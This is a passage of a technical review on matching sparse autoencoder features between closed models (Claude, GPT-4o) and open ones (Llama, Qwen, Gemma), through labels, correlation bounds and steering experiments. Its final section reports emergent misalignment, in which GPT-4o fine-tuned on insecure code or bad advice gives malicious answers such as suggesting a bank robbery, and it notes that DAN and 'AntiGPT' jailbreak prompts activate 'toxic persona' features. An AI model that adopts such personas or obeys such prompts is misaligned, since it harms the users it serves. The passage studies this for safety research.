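Write **a** for the closed feature's activations on all tokens, **p** for the predictions and **b** for the open feature's activations. Shift each list so that its average is zero and scale it to length 1. The correlation of any two lists is then their dot product. Let *r*₁ be the correlation of the predictions with the closed feature, and *r*₂ their correlation with the open one. Each feature splits into a part that follows the predictions and a part that the label misses:

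$$\mathbf{a} = r_1\mathbf{p} + \sqrt{1-r_1^2}\;\mathbf{u}, \qquad \mathbf{b} = r_2\mathbf{p} + \sqrt{1-r_2^2}\;\mathbf{v}$$

Here **u** and **v** have length 1 and are uncorrelated with **p**. Multiplying the two expressions gives the correlation between the features:

$$\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b} = r_1r_2 + \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}\;\,\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

The last factor can be anything from −1 to 1, so the correlation between the features lies in the range

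$$r_1r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

With *r*₁ = 0.6 and *r*₂ = 0.8, both terms are 0.48, and the range is 0 to 0.96. With *r*₁ = *r*₂ = 0.9, the range is 0.62 to 1.

An invented example shows how wide the first range is. The label is "years", and the language model marks 100 years in a large corpus. In all three rows of the table, the predictions correlate at about 0.6 with the closed feature and 0.8 with the open one.

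| Closed feature | Open feature | Correlation between them |
|---|---|---|
| Active on 36 of the years | Active on the other 64 | about 0 |
| Active on 36 of the years | Active on 64, including those 36 | about 0.75 |
| Strength 6 on all 100 years and 8 on 100 names of months | Strength 8 on the same years and 6 on the same months | about 0.96 |

In the first row, the two features are never active together, although the label predicts both fairly well. In the last row, the features are nearly identical because they share something the label leaves out.

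Both *r*₁ and *r*₂ must be high to guarantee a correlation of 0.7, the usual threshold for a match. If they are equal, each must be at least 0.92. If *r*₁ is 0.7, even an open feature that follows the predictions perfectly has a correlation of only 0.7 with the closed one. The limit is more useful for rejecting candidates. If *r*₁ is 0.9 and *r*₂ is 0.2, the features' correlation can't exceed 0.61.

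An outsider can measure *r*₂ but knows *r*₁ only if the company publishes it. Without *r*₁, a high *r*₂ puts no limit on how different the features may be. A published simulation score is the right kind of correlation, but *r*₁ and *r*₂ must be measured on the same text, and companies would probably measure *r*₁ on top-activating and random passages. A label that is too broad can score close to 1 on such passages and far lower on ordinary text, as with the feature for all years and the one for legal citations.

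### Explainers that test their labels

Recent work on open dictionaries gives some idea of how inaccurate ordinary labels are. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 test its own explanations. It proposed four explanations for a feature from the ten passages that activated the feature most strongly, wrote new text that should activate the feature if an explanation was right, and checked the actual activations. It then accepted, rejected or revised each explanation and tried again.

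Neuronpedia described one feature in a dictionary for Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions with "n't", but the feature was inactive on "won't" and "don't" and responded only to "can't". A Gemma 2 feature with a label about locks and multithreading was active on locking code in several programming languages but not on a sentence about a man turning the lock on a door. Someone with only a fixed list of code passages could not have told whether that feature also responded to physical locks without testing a new sentence like this one.

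Han and colleagues measured generative accuracy, or how reliably text written from a label activates the feature. At layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, it was 0.12 for Neuronpedia-style labels and 0.67 for theirs. The scores were much closer, at 0.52 and 0.68, when the labels were used to predict activations on existing text. A label can therefore look adequate on available passages and still fail on new ones. They tested only ten features per layer, and their method reached only 0.28 at layer 23 of the Qwen model.

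*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of feedback to train an explainer. The explainer receives a feature's direction and proposes several labels. Another model writes text from each label, and the feature's activation on that text determines which labels the explainer learns to prefer. The rejected labels include plausible ones whose text doesn't activate the feature. For instance, Neuronpedia labelled one Gemma 2 feature as coding syntax related to web development. The feature's activation was zero on text about an HTML button, but 135.54 on text about the Dart programming language written from the explainer's new label, above the recorded maximum of 80.589.

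Much of the improvement came from using a better labeller. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, generative accuracy was 34% for Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o mini wrote, and 54% to 56% for labels from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The trained explainer reached 58%. These figures are not correlations, so they can't be used as values of *r*₁, but they are a reason not to assume that an untested label has a high *r*₁. Anthropic labelled its 2024 features with an older model than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, although its researchers checked the showcase features carefully.

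Neither method can correct the label of a feature in a closed dictionary, because both need the feature's activations on new text, and He and colleagues' method also needs its direction. An outsider can test a candidate Llama feature on sentences written to fit Claude's label and on others written to narrowly miss it, but that would give no information about *r*₁.

### Good labels for untrained models

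A label with a high score predicts a feature's activations, but the feature may reflect the text more than anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this with models that had learned little or nothing. An earlier version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

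They trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had every weight redrawn at random, some kept the trained token embeddings but had the rest redrawn, and some used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with new random noise every time the token appeared. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each dictionary, and they scored the labels by fuzzing.

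On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In many settings, the dictionaries also reconstructed activations about as well for random models as for trained ones.

One possible reason is that a network with random weights still gives each word a consistent vector. Suppose the input is **x** = **Dz**, where **z** is a sparse list of what is present in the text and the columns of **D** are directions. Multiplying by a random matrix **W** gives

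$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse list **z** is the same, so a dictionary can still find a feature for a particular word and a language model can label it accurately. The noise in the control destroys this consistency. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs look sparser, but they don't settle which effect matters more.

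The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens in its top examples. If *q*ₜ is the share of the activation that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t$$

A feature active on one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models. It was generally lower in random models and did not rise in the same way, which suggests that their features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens.

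Matches between simple features can be weak evidence that two models learned the same thing. If Claude and Llama both have a feature labeled "the word 'windows'", and the label scores well for both, the match may show only that both models process English text. A researcher can check by randomizing the open model's weights, training a dictionary on the randomized model and repeating the matching procedure. If the closed model's features match these new features equally well, the original matches are no evidence that the two models learned the same thing.

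More abstract features are less likely to match merely because of patterns that a network with random weights would also pick up. Claude's code error feature, for example, is active on different mistakes in several programming languages, which such a network would be unlikely to group together. If a company publishes activation strengths, an outsider can compute a closed feature's entropy from its passages and give less weight to matches where that entropy is near zero.

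There is also evidence that label scores can distinguish trained models from random ones. Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference for one-layer models, and Heap and colleagues found a gap at 70 million parameters that narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, where dictionaries from trained models recovered much more structure than those from random ones, perhaps because useful chess concepts are not rare in the way that words are. They tested one family of language models, and they say that trained models may still contain much that random ones lack. They object to using average label scores as proof of it.

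### Natural language autoencoders

The labelling pipelines above mostly start from example passages. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a method that reads activations directly. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns one activation vector **h** into a text *z*, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector. Training reduces the average reconstruction error:

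$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\mathbf{h})$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. Nothing in this loss requires the text to be readable. The Anthropic team therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that led to good reconstructions. The reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance after the first stage and 60% to 80% by the end.

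The descriptions are often wrong in their details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more often right, and that claims recurring over several tokens were more reliable. The descriptions were broadly supported by Anthropic's sparse autoencoder features but tended to be more specific than them. This is a problem for matching, because telling a feature from its close neighbours depends on details.

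Anthropic released trained NLAs for several open models, and Neuronpedia hosts two of them. In a Neuronpedia blog post, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave Gemma's verbalizer a sparse autoencoder feature's direction instead of an activation. The verbalizer produced passable labels for some features. They call the test "super unscientific" and say they don't know why it sometimes works.

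### From Qwen to Gemma

A verbalizer that can describe a feature's direction might also describe a direction from another model if someone first translates it into the verbalizer's activation space. An independent researcher tried this in 2026 with 45 features from Qwen2.5-7B and the verbalizer for Gemma 3 27B, and published the results informally.

The first step was to find a map between the two spaces. The researcher ran 1,000 Wikipedia sentences through both models, averaged the activations over each sentence, and kept a fifth of the sentences for testing. Write **q**ₛ for Qwen's average activation on sentence *s* and **g**ₛ for Gemma's. Ridge regression finds the matrix **M** that minimizes

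$$\sum_s \|\mathbf{M}\mathbf{q}_s - \mathbf{g}_s\|^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{M}\|^2$$

where the second term keeps the numbers in **M** small, and λ was 100. On the test sentences, the mapped vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.868 with Gemma's real ones.

The researcher then applied **M** to each Qwen feature's direction and had Gemma's verbalizer describe the result. For comparison, Qwen's own verbalizer described the original direction. The researcher measured success by each feature's gain, which was the embedding similarity between its two descriptions minus the average similarity between Gemma's description and Qwen's descriptions of the other 44 features. For example, if Gemma's description of the weather feature had a similarity of 0.60 to Qwen's description of the same feature and an average of 0.40 to the others, the gain would be 0.20. Subtracting the average corrects for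 the similarity that comes from the descriptions' similar format.

The average gain was 0.163, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.118 to 0.207. Mixing each mapped direction with Gemma's average activation over 100 sentences, to make it more like an ordinary activation, raised the average gain to 0.209. So the descriptions carried information about the particular feature from one model to the other.

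Neuronpedia labels one of the Qwen features "food and recipes", but Gemma's verbalizer described the feature's mapped direction in terms of mushrooms. A reader with only Gemma's description would have mistaken a general food feature for a narrow one. The map could be at fault. The researcher fitted it to 800 sentences, so it can carry over at most 800 of the 3,584 independent directions in Qwen's activation space. The verbalizer also tends to invent details, which is an equally plausible cause.

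The result is encouraging but small. The features covered widely separated subjects such as war, music and medicine, so a vague description could still be closest to its correct match. A harder test would use 45 features that all concern one subject, such as food. An average gain also doesn't show how often the correct feature ranked first.

The experiment can't be run on a closed dictionary because it needs the directions and activations that Anthropic and OpenAI withhold. Outsiders do have the labels, and Gemma's reconstructor can turn a label into a vector in Gemma's space, which a researcher could then compare with Gemma's features. Lin and Chanin tried this with labels for Gemma's own features, which should be easier, and the vectors almost always had very low similarity to the right directions. Comparing the label with the verbalizer's descriptions of open features worked better, but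 this is still a search by label, with a different labeller for the open features.

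## Golden Gate Claude and the Eiffel Tower Llama

Labels and passages describe when a feature is active, but not how it affects the model's answers. In May 2024, Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* introduced a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, which anyone could talk to for 24 hours to see the effect. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Its love story was about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, reported that its first suggestion for a pet pelican's name was "Golden Gate".

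Anthropic stressed that it had not told the model to pretend or trained it on extra data. An outsider can also amplify a feature in an open model such as Llama. If a Llama feature with a similar label produces a similar obsession, the two features seem to match in how they affect the output as well as in what activates them.

### Clamping and adding

Templeton and colleagues first split the model's activation on each token into the part that the dictionary reconstructs and the error that it misses. They then replaced the activation of one feature, *f*ᵢ(**x**), with a fixed value *c*, and left the other features and the error unchanged. This is called clamping, and it amounts to

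$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where **d**ᵢ is the feature's direction, with length 1. They did this on every token. A simpler method adds the same amount everywhere, whatever the feature's activation already is:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + c\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Adding and clamping have the same effect wherever the feature is inactive. Suppose *c* is 8. On a token unrelated to the concept, both methods add 8. If the model writes the landmark's name and the feature's own activation on that token is 4, adding raises it to 12, while clamping holds it at 8.

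Templeton and colleagues usually tried clamping the feature to values between −10 and 10 times its maximum. At around 100 times, the model typically repeated one token indefinitely. They suspect that values above the normal range are needed because a real mention of the bridge would activate several related features, while clamping raises only one.

Even with Claude's weights, an exact reproduction of Golden Gate Claude would need the feature's direction, the number of the middle layer and the strength used in the public demonstration, none of which Anthropic has disclosed.

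### The Eiffel Tower Llama

In November 2025, a researcher in Paris published an attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge. The experiment shows what happens when an outsider follows Anthropic's method with an open dictionary. It can't show whether Llama has a counterpart of Claude's bridge feature, because it used a different concept.

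The researcher searched Neuronpedia's labels for the features in dictionaries that another team had trained to study misaligned personas. These dictionaries covered seven of Llama's 32 layers. The researcher kept 19 features whose top examples were clearly about the Eiffel Tower and discarded features for Paris, towers or landmarks in general, and word fragments such as "iff". Layer 15, near the middle of the model, had only one suitable feature, number 21576, with a maximum recorded activation of 4.77.

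Strengths of 5 to 10 times the maximum, as in Anthropic's published examples, would be about 24 to 48, but almost anything above 20 produced gibberish. Below that, the right strength depended on the question. At a strength of 8, Llama answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, but at 11 it answered with repetitive nonsense. When the researcher asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect beyond a possible hint of French food and culture, while 11 produced a clear mention of the tower.

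To find the best strength, the researcher tested a range of values on 50 prompts and had a language model grade each answer from 0 to 2 on three criteria: how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The criteria came from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods by Wu, Arora and colleagues. Weak steering left the answers unchanged. As the strength approached half the typical length of the layer's activation vectors, which is about 15, the tower began to appear and the other two scores fell sharply. With stronger steering, the concept disappeared too, and the model wrote strings such as "E E E E E".

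The best value was therefore about half the typical activation length, which the researcher puts at about twice the feature's maximum. Anthropic's higher multiples may seem less strange when they are also compared with activation length. The Llama feature's maximum is about a third of the typical length, so ten times that maximum is more than three times the typical length. If the maximum of Claude's bridge feature were a twentieth of the typical length, ten times that maximum would also be half the typical length. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published the ratio. Another possible explanation is that a larger model tolerates stronger steering.

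On a larger set of 400 prompts, the best setting scored 1.03 for concept, 1.35 for instruction following and 0.78 for fluency. The overall score for each answer is the harmonic mean of its three grades:

$$\text{overall} = \frac{3}{1/\text{concept} + 1/\text{instruction} + 1/\text{fluency}}$$

An answer with a zero on any criterion gets zero overall. The average overall score was 0.44, which is worse than the separate scores suggest. The lowest nonzero overall score is 1, for an answer with three grades of 1, so at least 56% of the answers must have scored zero on at least one criterion. An unsteered Llama with a system prompt to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response scored 1.67.

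Clamping the feature gave a higher concept score than adding did and didn't lower the other two scores, whereas Wu and colleagues had found clamping less effective on Google's Gemma models. The researcher suggests that clamping might prevent excessive activations, or that it might overcome other features that suppress the tower. The first explanation is more likely if the researcher used Anthropic's formula. A feature's own activation is never negative, so for the same *c*, clamping never increases it by more than adding does, and increases it by less when the text already mentions the tower.

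Reducing the randomness of word choice and penalizing repeated words also made the answers more fluent. These corrections suit a demonstration, but someone comparing two features should also keep the uncorrected answers, because the tendency to repeat is part of the feature's effect.

Finally, the researcher steered with two features at once, then with eight from four layers. Fluency and instruction following improved, but the concept score fell slightly, so the overall gain was marginal. The features may be redundant, since those in layers 15 and 19 shared several top examples. If several features in different layers have much the same effect, we can't tell by steering which one is the counterpart of a feature in Claude.

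### AxBench

The weak results for Llama agree with those of Wu and colleagues. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, they steered the model on ten ordinary instructions at 14 strengths, used five of the instructions to choose the best strength, and reported the scores on the other five. They also measured how well each method detected the concept in text. The score is the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

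| Method | Detecting the concept (0 to 1) | Steering toward it (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The fourth row matters most for matching. For this method, Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature that best separated text with the concept from text without it. Detection improved greatly, but steering became slightly worse. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as any method but barely steered the model. A researcher who matches features by shared text is also choosing them by what activates them, so even an excellent match of that kind may fail to reproduce a steering demonstration.

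Wu and colleagues blame the low scores partly on the labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. A feature that steers well toward something its label doesn't describe would fail their test.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give a different explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They argue that many features, which they call input features, mainly respond to what is in the text and have little direct influence on what the model writes next. An output feature raises the probability of a recognisable group of words.

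To tell them apart, they first multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into predictions. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they steer the model strongly on the neutral phrase "In my experience," and look at the token from the list that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank *r* and probability *p*, and the vocabulary has *V* tokens, they compute

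$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma model was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. With weak steering, the model wrote about a woman in the distance, and with moderate steering, it wrote about a teacher. Arad and colleagues still count the latter as no effect. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its list consisted of forms of "hair", and at the right steering strength the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

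After seeing the steered output of the "primary" feature, someone who wants a model to talk about schools could reasonably choose it, and someone searching for a feature for the word "primary" could reject it. The feature's label would be accurate in both cases.

Input and output scores depend strongly on a feature's layer. In the first half of the Gemma models, Arad and colleagues found high input scores and output scores near zero, while in the last third they found the reverse. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. Claude's bridge feature came from the middle and had an obvious effect, so a low output score doesn't mean a feature has no influence. The score measures only the next token after one short phrase, and a middle-layer feature may act through many later steps.

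Llama shows a similar division. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared each feature's encoder weights with the vectors for input tokens, and its direction with the weights for predicting output tokens. Clear matches to input tokens were very common in the first layers of Llama 3.1 8B and almost absent after the first third. Clear matches to output tokens were almost absent at the start, but more than half of the features in the final layer had one. In Gemma 2, which uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, both kinds of match were common near both ends of the model and rarer in the middle. A rule about depth from one open model may therefore not hold for a closed one. Features from OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, which comes from late in the model, may also serve a different function from Llama features with the same label in the middle layers.

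### How much better steering can get

When Arad and colleagues removed features with low output scores, average results on AxBench rose to two or three times those Wu and colleagues had reported. Only part of the improvement came from the filter. In layer 31 of the larger Gemma, Wu and colleagues reported a score of 0.140. Arad and colleagues got 0.387 when they reran the test without a filter, and 0.470 with it. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the gap between the two unfiltered scores. In layer 20 the filter mattered more, raising the score from 0.293 to 0.546.

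Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, went further by replacing the labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, where users tag each post with its topics. For every feature and tag, they tested whether the share of tokens on which the feature was active could predict the tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs. Then they clamped each feature at strengths from 100 to 575 and chose the best value for each pair. (They present this last step as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues also describe choosing a strength for each concept.)

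For several forums, the steered answers scored about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, did on the same model in AxBench (around 0.6). The full title claims that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. This holds against some methods in AxBench, but Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that prompting still did better. They also found that the judge sometimes gave a concept score of zero to answers that plainly included the concept.

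Removing the output score from Jørgensen and Hansen's selection made only a modest difference. This is hard to reconcile with the AxBench result that better detection doesn't improve steering. Perhaps a feature's response predicts its effect well only in the strongest and best-labelled cases, since they kept 50 pairs per forum, while Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for each of 500 concepts.

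Both replies show that some features steer well, so AxBench alone isn't a good reason to dismiss the whole approach. They are less useful to someone trying to match a particular feature from a closed dictionary, who can't swap a candidate that steers poorly for one that steers better.

### What similar steering shows

Suppose steering Llama with a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" makes it call itself a bridge, as Claude did. This is good evidence that the label fits the feature's effect on Llama and that both models can be pushed toward the topic. It is much weaker evidence that the two features are counterparts, because many directions can push a model toward the same topic. For example, steering Claude with its transit infrastructure feature also made it mention a bridge. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues took seven cases where steering with a feature had worked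 and built another direction for each from one or two pairs of examples. In two of the seven, the new direction steered about as well as the feature.

The published demonstrations were also selected from millions of features. The three examples in Anthropic's announcement don't show how often Golden Gate Claude gave an ordinary or incoherent answer, and the paper doesn't report what share of features failed to steer. Steering can have modest effects, as when Llama's coffee feature changed the model's stated favourite drink. Comparing a typical Llama feature with one of Anthropic's best would therefore make the models look more different than they are.

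The value of a successful reproduction depends on how often wrong candidates would also succeed. In the earlier example of matching by label, the top candidate was right about 22% of the time. Suppose that steering with the true counterpart reproduces the published behaviour 60% of the time, and that steering with a related but wrong feature does so 40% of the time. After a success, the probability that the candidate is right is

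$$\frac{0.22 \times 0.6}{0.22 \times 0.6 + 0.78 \times 0.4} \approx 30\%$$

After a failure, the probability is about 16%. Neither result changes the probability much. If wrong candidates succeeded only 5% of the time, a success would raise it to 77%, so the choice of what to compare the candidate with matters a lot.

Steering can fail for many reasons besides the lack of a counterpart. A researcher who had tried only Anthropic's multiples on feature 21576 would have seen only gibberish, and might have concluded that Llama can't be steered toward the Eiffel Tower. The right strength may also lie between two values the researcher tried, or the candidate may be an input feature from too early a layer. An 8-billion-parameter model may break down under a disturbance that a larger one can withstand.

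### Controls that would strengthen the inference

The simplest control is to steer with random vectors of the same length at the same layer. They show how much of the loss of fluency comes from the size of the disturbance alone. But they are too weak a baseline for judging how well steering produces the concept. Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, with the feature's direction. A random vector of length 8 therefore moves the activation only about 0.13 along that direction, and hardly any such vectors will make the model mention the Eiffel Tower.

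Comparing a feature with other real features is a harder test. Liu and Deng paired each feature that had a clear group of output tokens with one from the same layer that didn't, matched the pairs for size, and set each feature to zero on a passage where both were active. The feature with the clear group had the larger effect on the predicted token in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Setting a feature to zero also keeps the model closer to its normal range than pushing the feature to several times its maximum.

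The candidate's neighbours are the most useful comparisons for matching. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that features whose directions were close to that of a linear probe for the target behaviour tended to steer about equally well. The features for Paris, towers and famous landmarks that the Paris researcher set aside would make good controls. If the landmarks feature also made Llama claim to be a metal structure, the researcher couldn't use that behaviour to identify the Eiffel Tower feature.

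Side effects may help distinguish neighbouring features that share a main effect. Two features might both make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge, but one might also bring up fog and San Francisco, and the other toll roads and engineering. Researchers could collect a few hundred answers from each model and ask readers to pair answers across models without knowing which feature produced them. They should include answers from models that were only prompted to mention the bridge, because if readers pair those equally well, the similarity comes from the topic rather than the features.

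A dose-response curve, which plots an effect against steering strength, provides more information than one successful answer. For the Eiffel Tower Llama, the concept score rose and then fell while fluency dropped. Matching features in two models might reach these turning points in the same order and at similar fractions of the typical activation length. But the curve's shape also depends on the layer. Wu and colleagues found that the concept score rose and fell with strength in the earlier layers they tested but mostly kept rising in the later ones, so a matching feature taken from a different depth could produce a different curve.

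Outsiders can run all of these controls on Llama but none on Claude. Anthropic could provide much of the missing evidence without releasing weights. It could publish Claude's answers to a fixed set of prompts with the bridge feature and a few of its neighbours each set to several strengths, and give each strength as a fraction of the typical activation length.

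## GPT-4o's misaligned persona features, looked for in Llama and Qwen

Searches by label, by passage and by steering start from one published feature and look for its counterpart in an open model. Researchers can instead repeat the experiment that revealed the feature, doing to an open model what the company did to its closed one and recording which features respond. The most complete example concerns a strange side effect of fine-tuning.

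In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on other kinds of bad advice has the same effect. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), for example, GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong information about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. The insecure code can't be the whole cause, because the misalignment largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts.

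### GPT-4o before and after bad advice

To find out what changes inside the model, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and another copy on insecure code. For each feature, they computed the change

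$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

where the bars mark averages over 44 open-ended test prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They averaged this change over nine misaligned models and numbered the features by rank, so feature 1 rose the most.

A feature's activation can rise without causing misalignment, so Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers. For each of these, they looked for the greatest steering strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, then selected the ten features that controlled misalignment best. The strongest was feature 10, and none of the nine features whose activation had risen more made the final list.

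Feature 10 is the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. In the main comparison, the increase in its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, its activation rose substantially even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Six of the other nine features concern sarcasm or something similar, such as scathing reviews.

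Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. Strengthening a character who would give harmful medical advice makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data easier to predict, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. They tested part of this explanation by adding the toxic persona direction to the original model, which then predicted the bad advice better and nearly all of the good advice worse.

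### What OpenAI published about the ten features

OpenAI published a label for each of the ten features, along with the tokens its direction promotes most. For the toxic persona, these include "killing", "attackers" and "executions". OpenAI also published a few top-activating passages for the four strongest features, taken from public collections of web text and chats. It released the fine-tuning datasets, test prompts and grading instructions, but not the dictionary.

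The web passages for the toxic persona would be hard to use for matching features by shared text. They include a secretly recorded conversation between German airmen laughing about air raids, a satirical history of Texas, and a news report about an award for sexist remarks. Wang and colleagues note that the highest activations often don't fall on the most revealing words. A Llama or Qwen feature for the same kind of character might be active throughout the same passages but peak on different tokens, and so fail a token-by-token comparison.

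Searching by label is difficult here because OpenAI gave the feature two labels. OpenAI's announcement calls it the "misaligned persona" and gives as examples, besides the airmen, a schemer from Harry Potter fan fiction and a man boasting of a method for seducing women.

### The same experiment on Llama and Qwen

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, describe similar experiments on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They trained the Llama dictionaries in which the Paris researcher later found the Eiffel Tower feature. They did the work in May 2025 and stopped when they learned of OpenAI's. Their post calls the result a partial replication, and its method differs from OpenAI's at almost every step:

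| | GPT-4o | Llama and Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | 2.1 million features | 131,072 features per layer |
| Version of the model used for training the dictionary | Before chat training | After chat training |
| Training text | 136 billion tokens of pre-training text | 500 million tokens, about 70% pre-training text and 30% chat, with 0.5% bad advice and insecure code |
| Layer | Middle | 11 of 32 in Llama, 15 of 28 in Qwen |
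| Fine-tuning data | Wrong advice in eight subjects, and insecure code | Bad medical advice |
| Prompts for the comparison | 44 open-ended prompts | The medical questions from fine-tuning |
| Tokens compared | All except the system message | The last one before the answer |
| Measure of change | Rise in the feature's activation | Similarity of the feature's direction to the overall change |
| Final choice of features | Strength of steering | Human judgement, aided by labels and steering |

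Arditi and Chen averaged the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, took the difference **δ** between the two averages, and computed its cosine similarity with each feature's direction. This can rank features differently from OpenAI's measure. Suppose fine-tuning moves the average activation by (1, 0), and the dictionary has a villain feature with direction (1, 0) and a sarcasm feature with direction (0.8, 0.6). The similarities are 1 and 0.8, so both features rank high. But the dictionary can reconstruct the whole change with the villain feature alone. If it does, the sarcasm feature stays at zero and shows no rise under OpenAI's measure.

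Arditi and Chen kept the 200 features with the highest similarity in each layer. To choose a layer, they wrote 32 questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet, each with one decent and one bad answer. They then measured how much steering with each feature raised the probability of the bad answer. The most effective features were concentrated around layers 7 to 11 in Llama and 11 to 15 in Qwen. Claude then labelled the features from their top-activating passages and rated their relevance to misalignment. Using these labels and ratings, Arditi and Chen went through the 200 features by hand and presented ten for each model.

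The ten Llama features have similarities between 0.079 and 0.134, whereas the best of 131,072 random directions in Llama's activation space would reach only about 0.07. But no single feature accounts for much of the change. The highest similarity, 0.134, corresponds to about 2% of the squared length of **δ**, and the ten together account for about 11% if their directions are roughly perpendicular.

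### Shared themes and similar effects

Arditi and Chen note that both they and OpenAI found features for prompts that ask a chatbot to adopt an unrestricted persona, and for unpleasant traits such as sarcasm and manipulation. One Llama feature is active on versions of the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompt that ask for an evil character. Wang and colleagues found that prompts of this general kind activate the toxic persona feature more strongly than other attempts to bypass a chatbot's rules.

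The agreement is looser when the lists are set side by side:

| Theme | GPT-4o | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil or unrestricted personas | 10 | 87027, 78960 | None of the ten |
| Doing the opposite | 340, "what not to do" | 33274, active on "AntiGPT" prompts | None of the ten |
| Sarcasm | 89, 31, 55 and others | None of the ten | 94077, 31258 |
| Manipulation and abuse | 10, whose label includes "dysfunctional relationships" | 91105, 16205 | None of the ten |
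| Villains and conflict in fiction | 274 | 117666 | 89766 |

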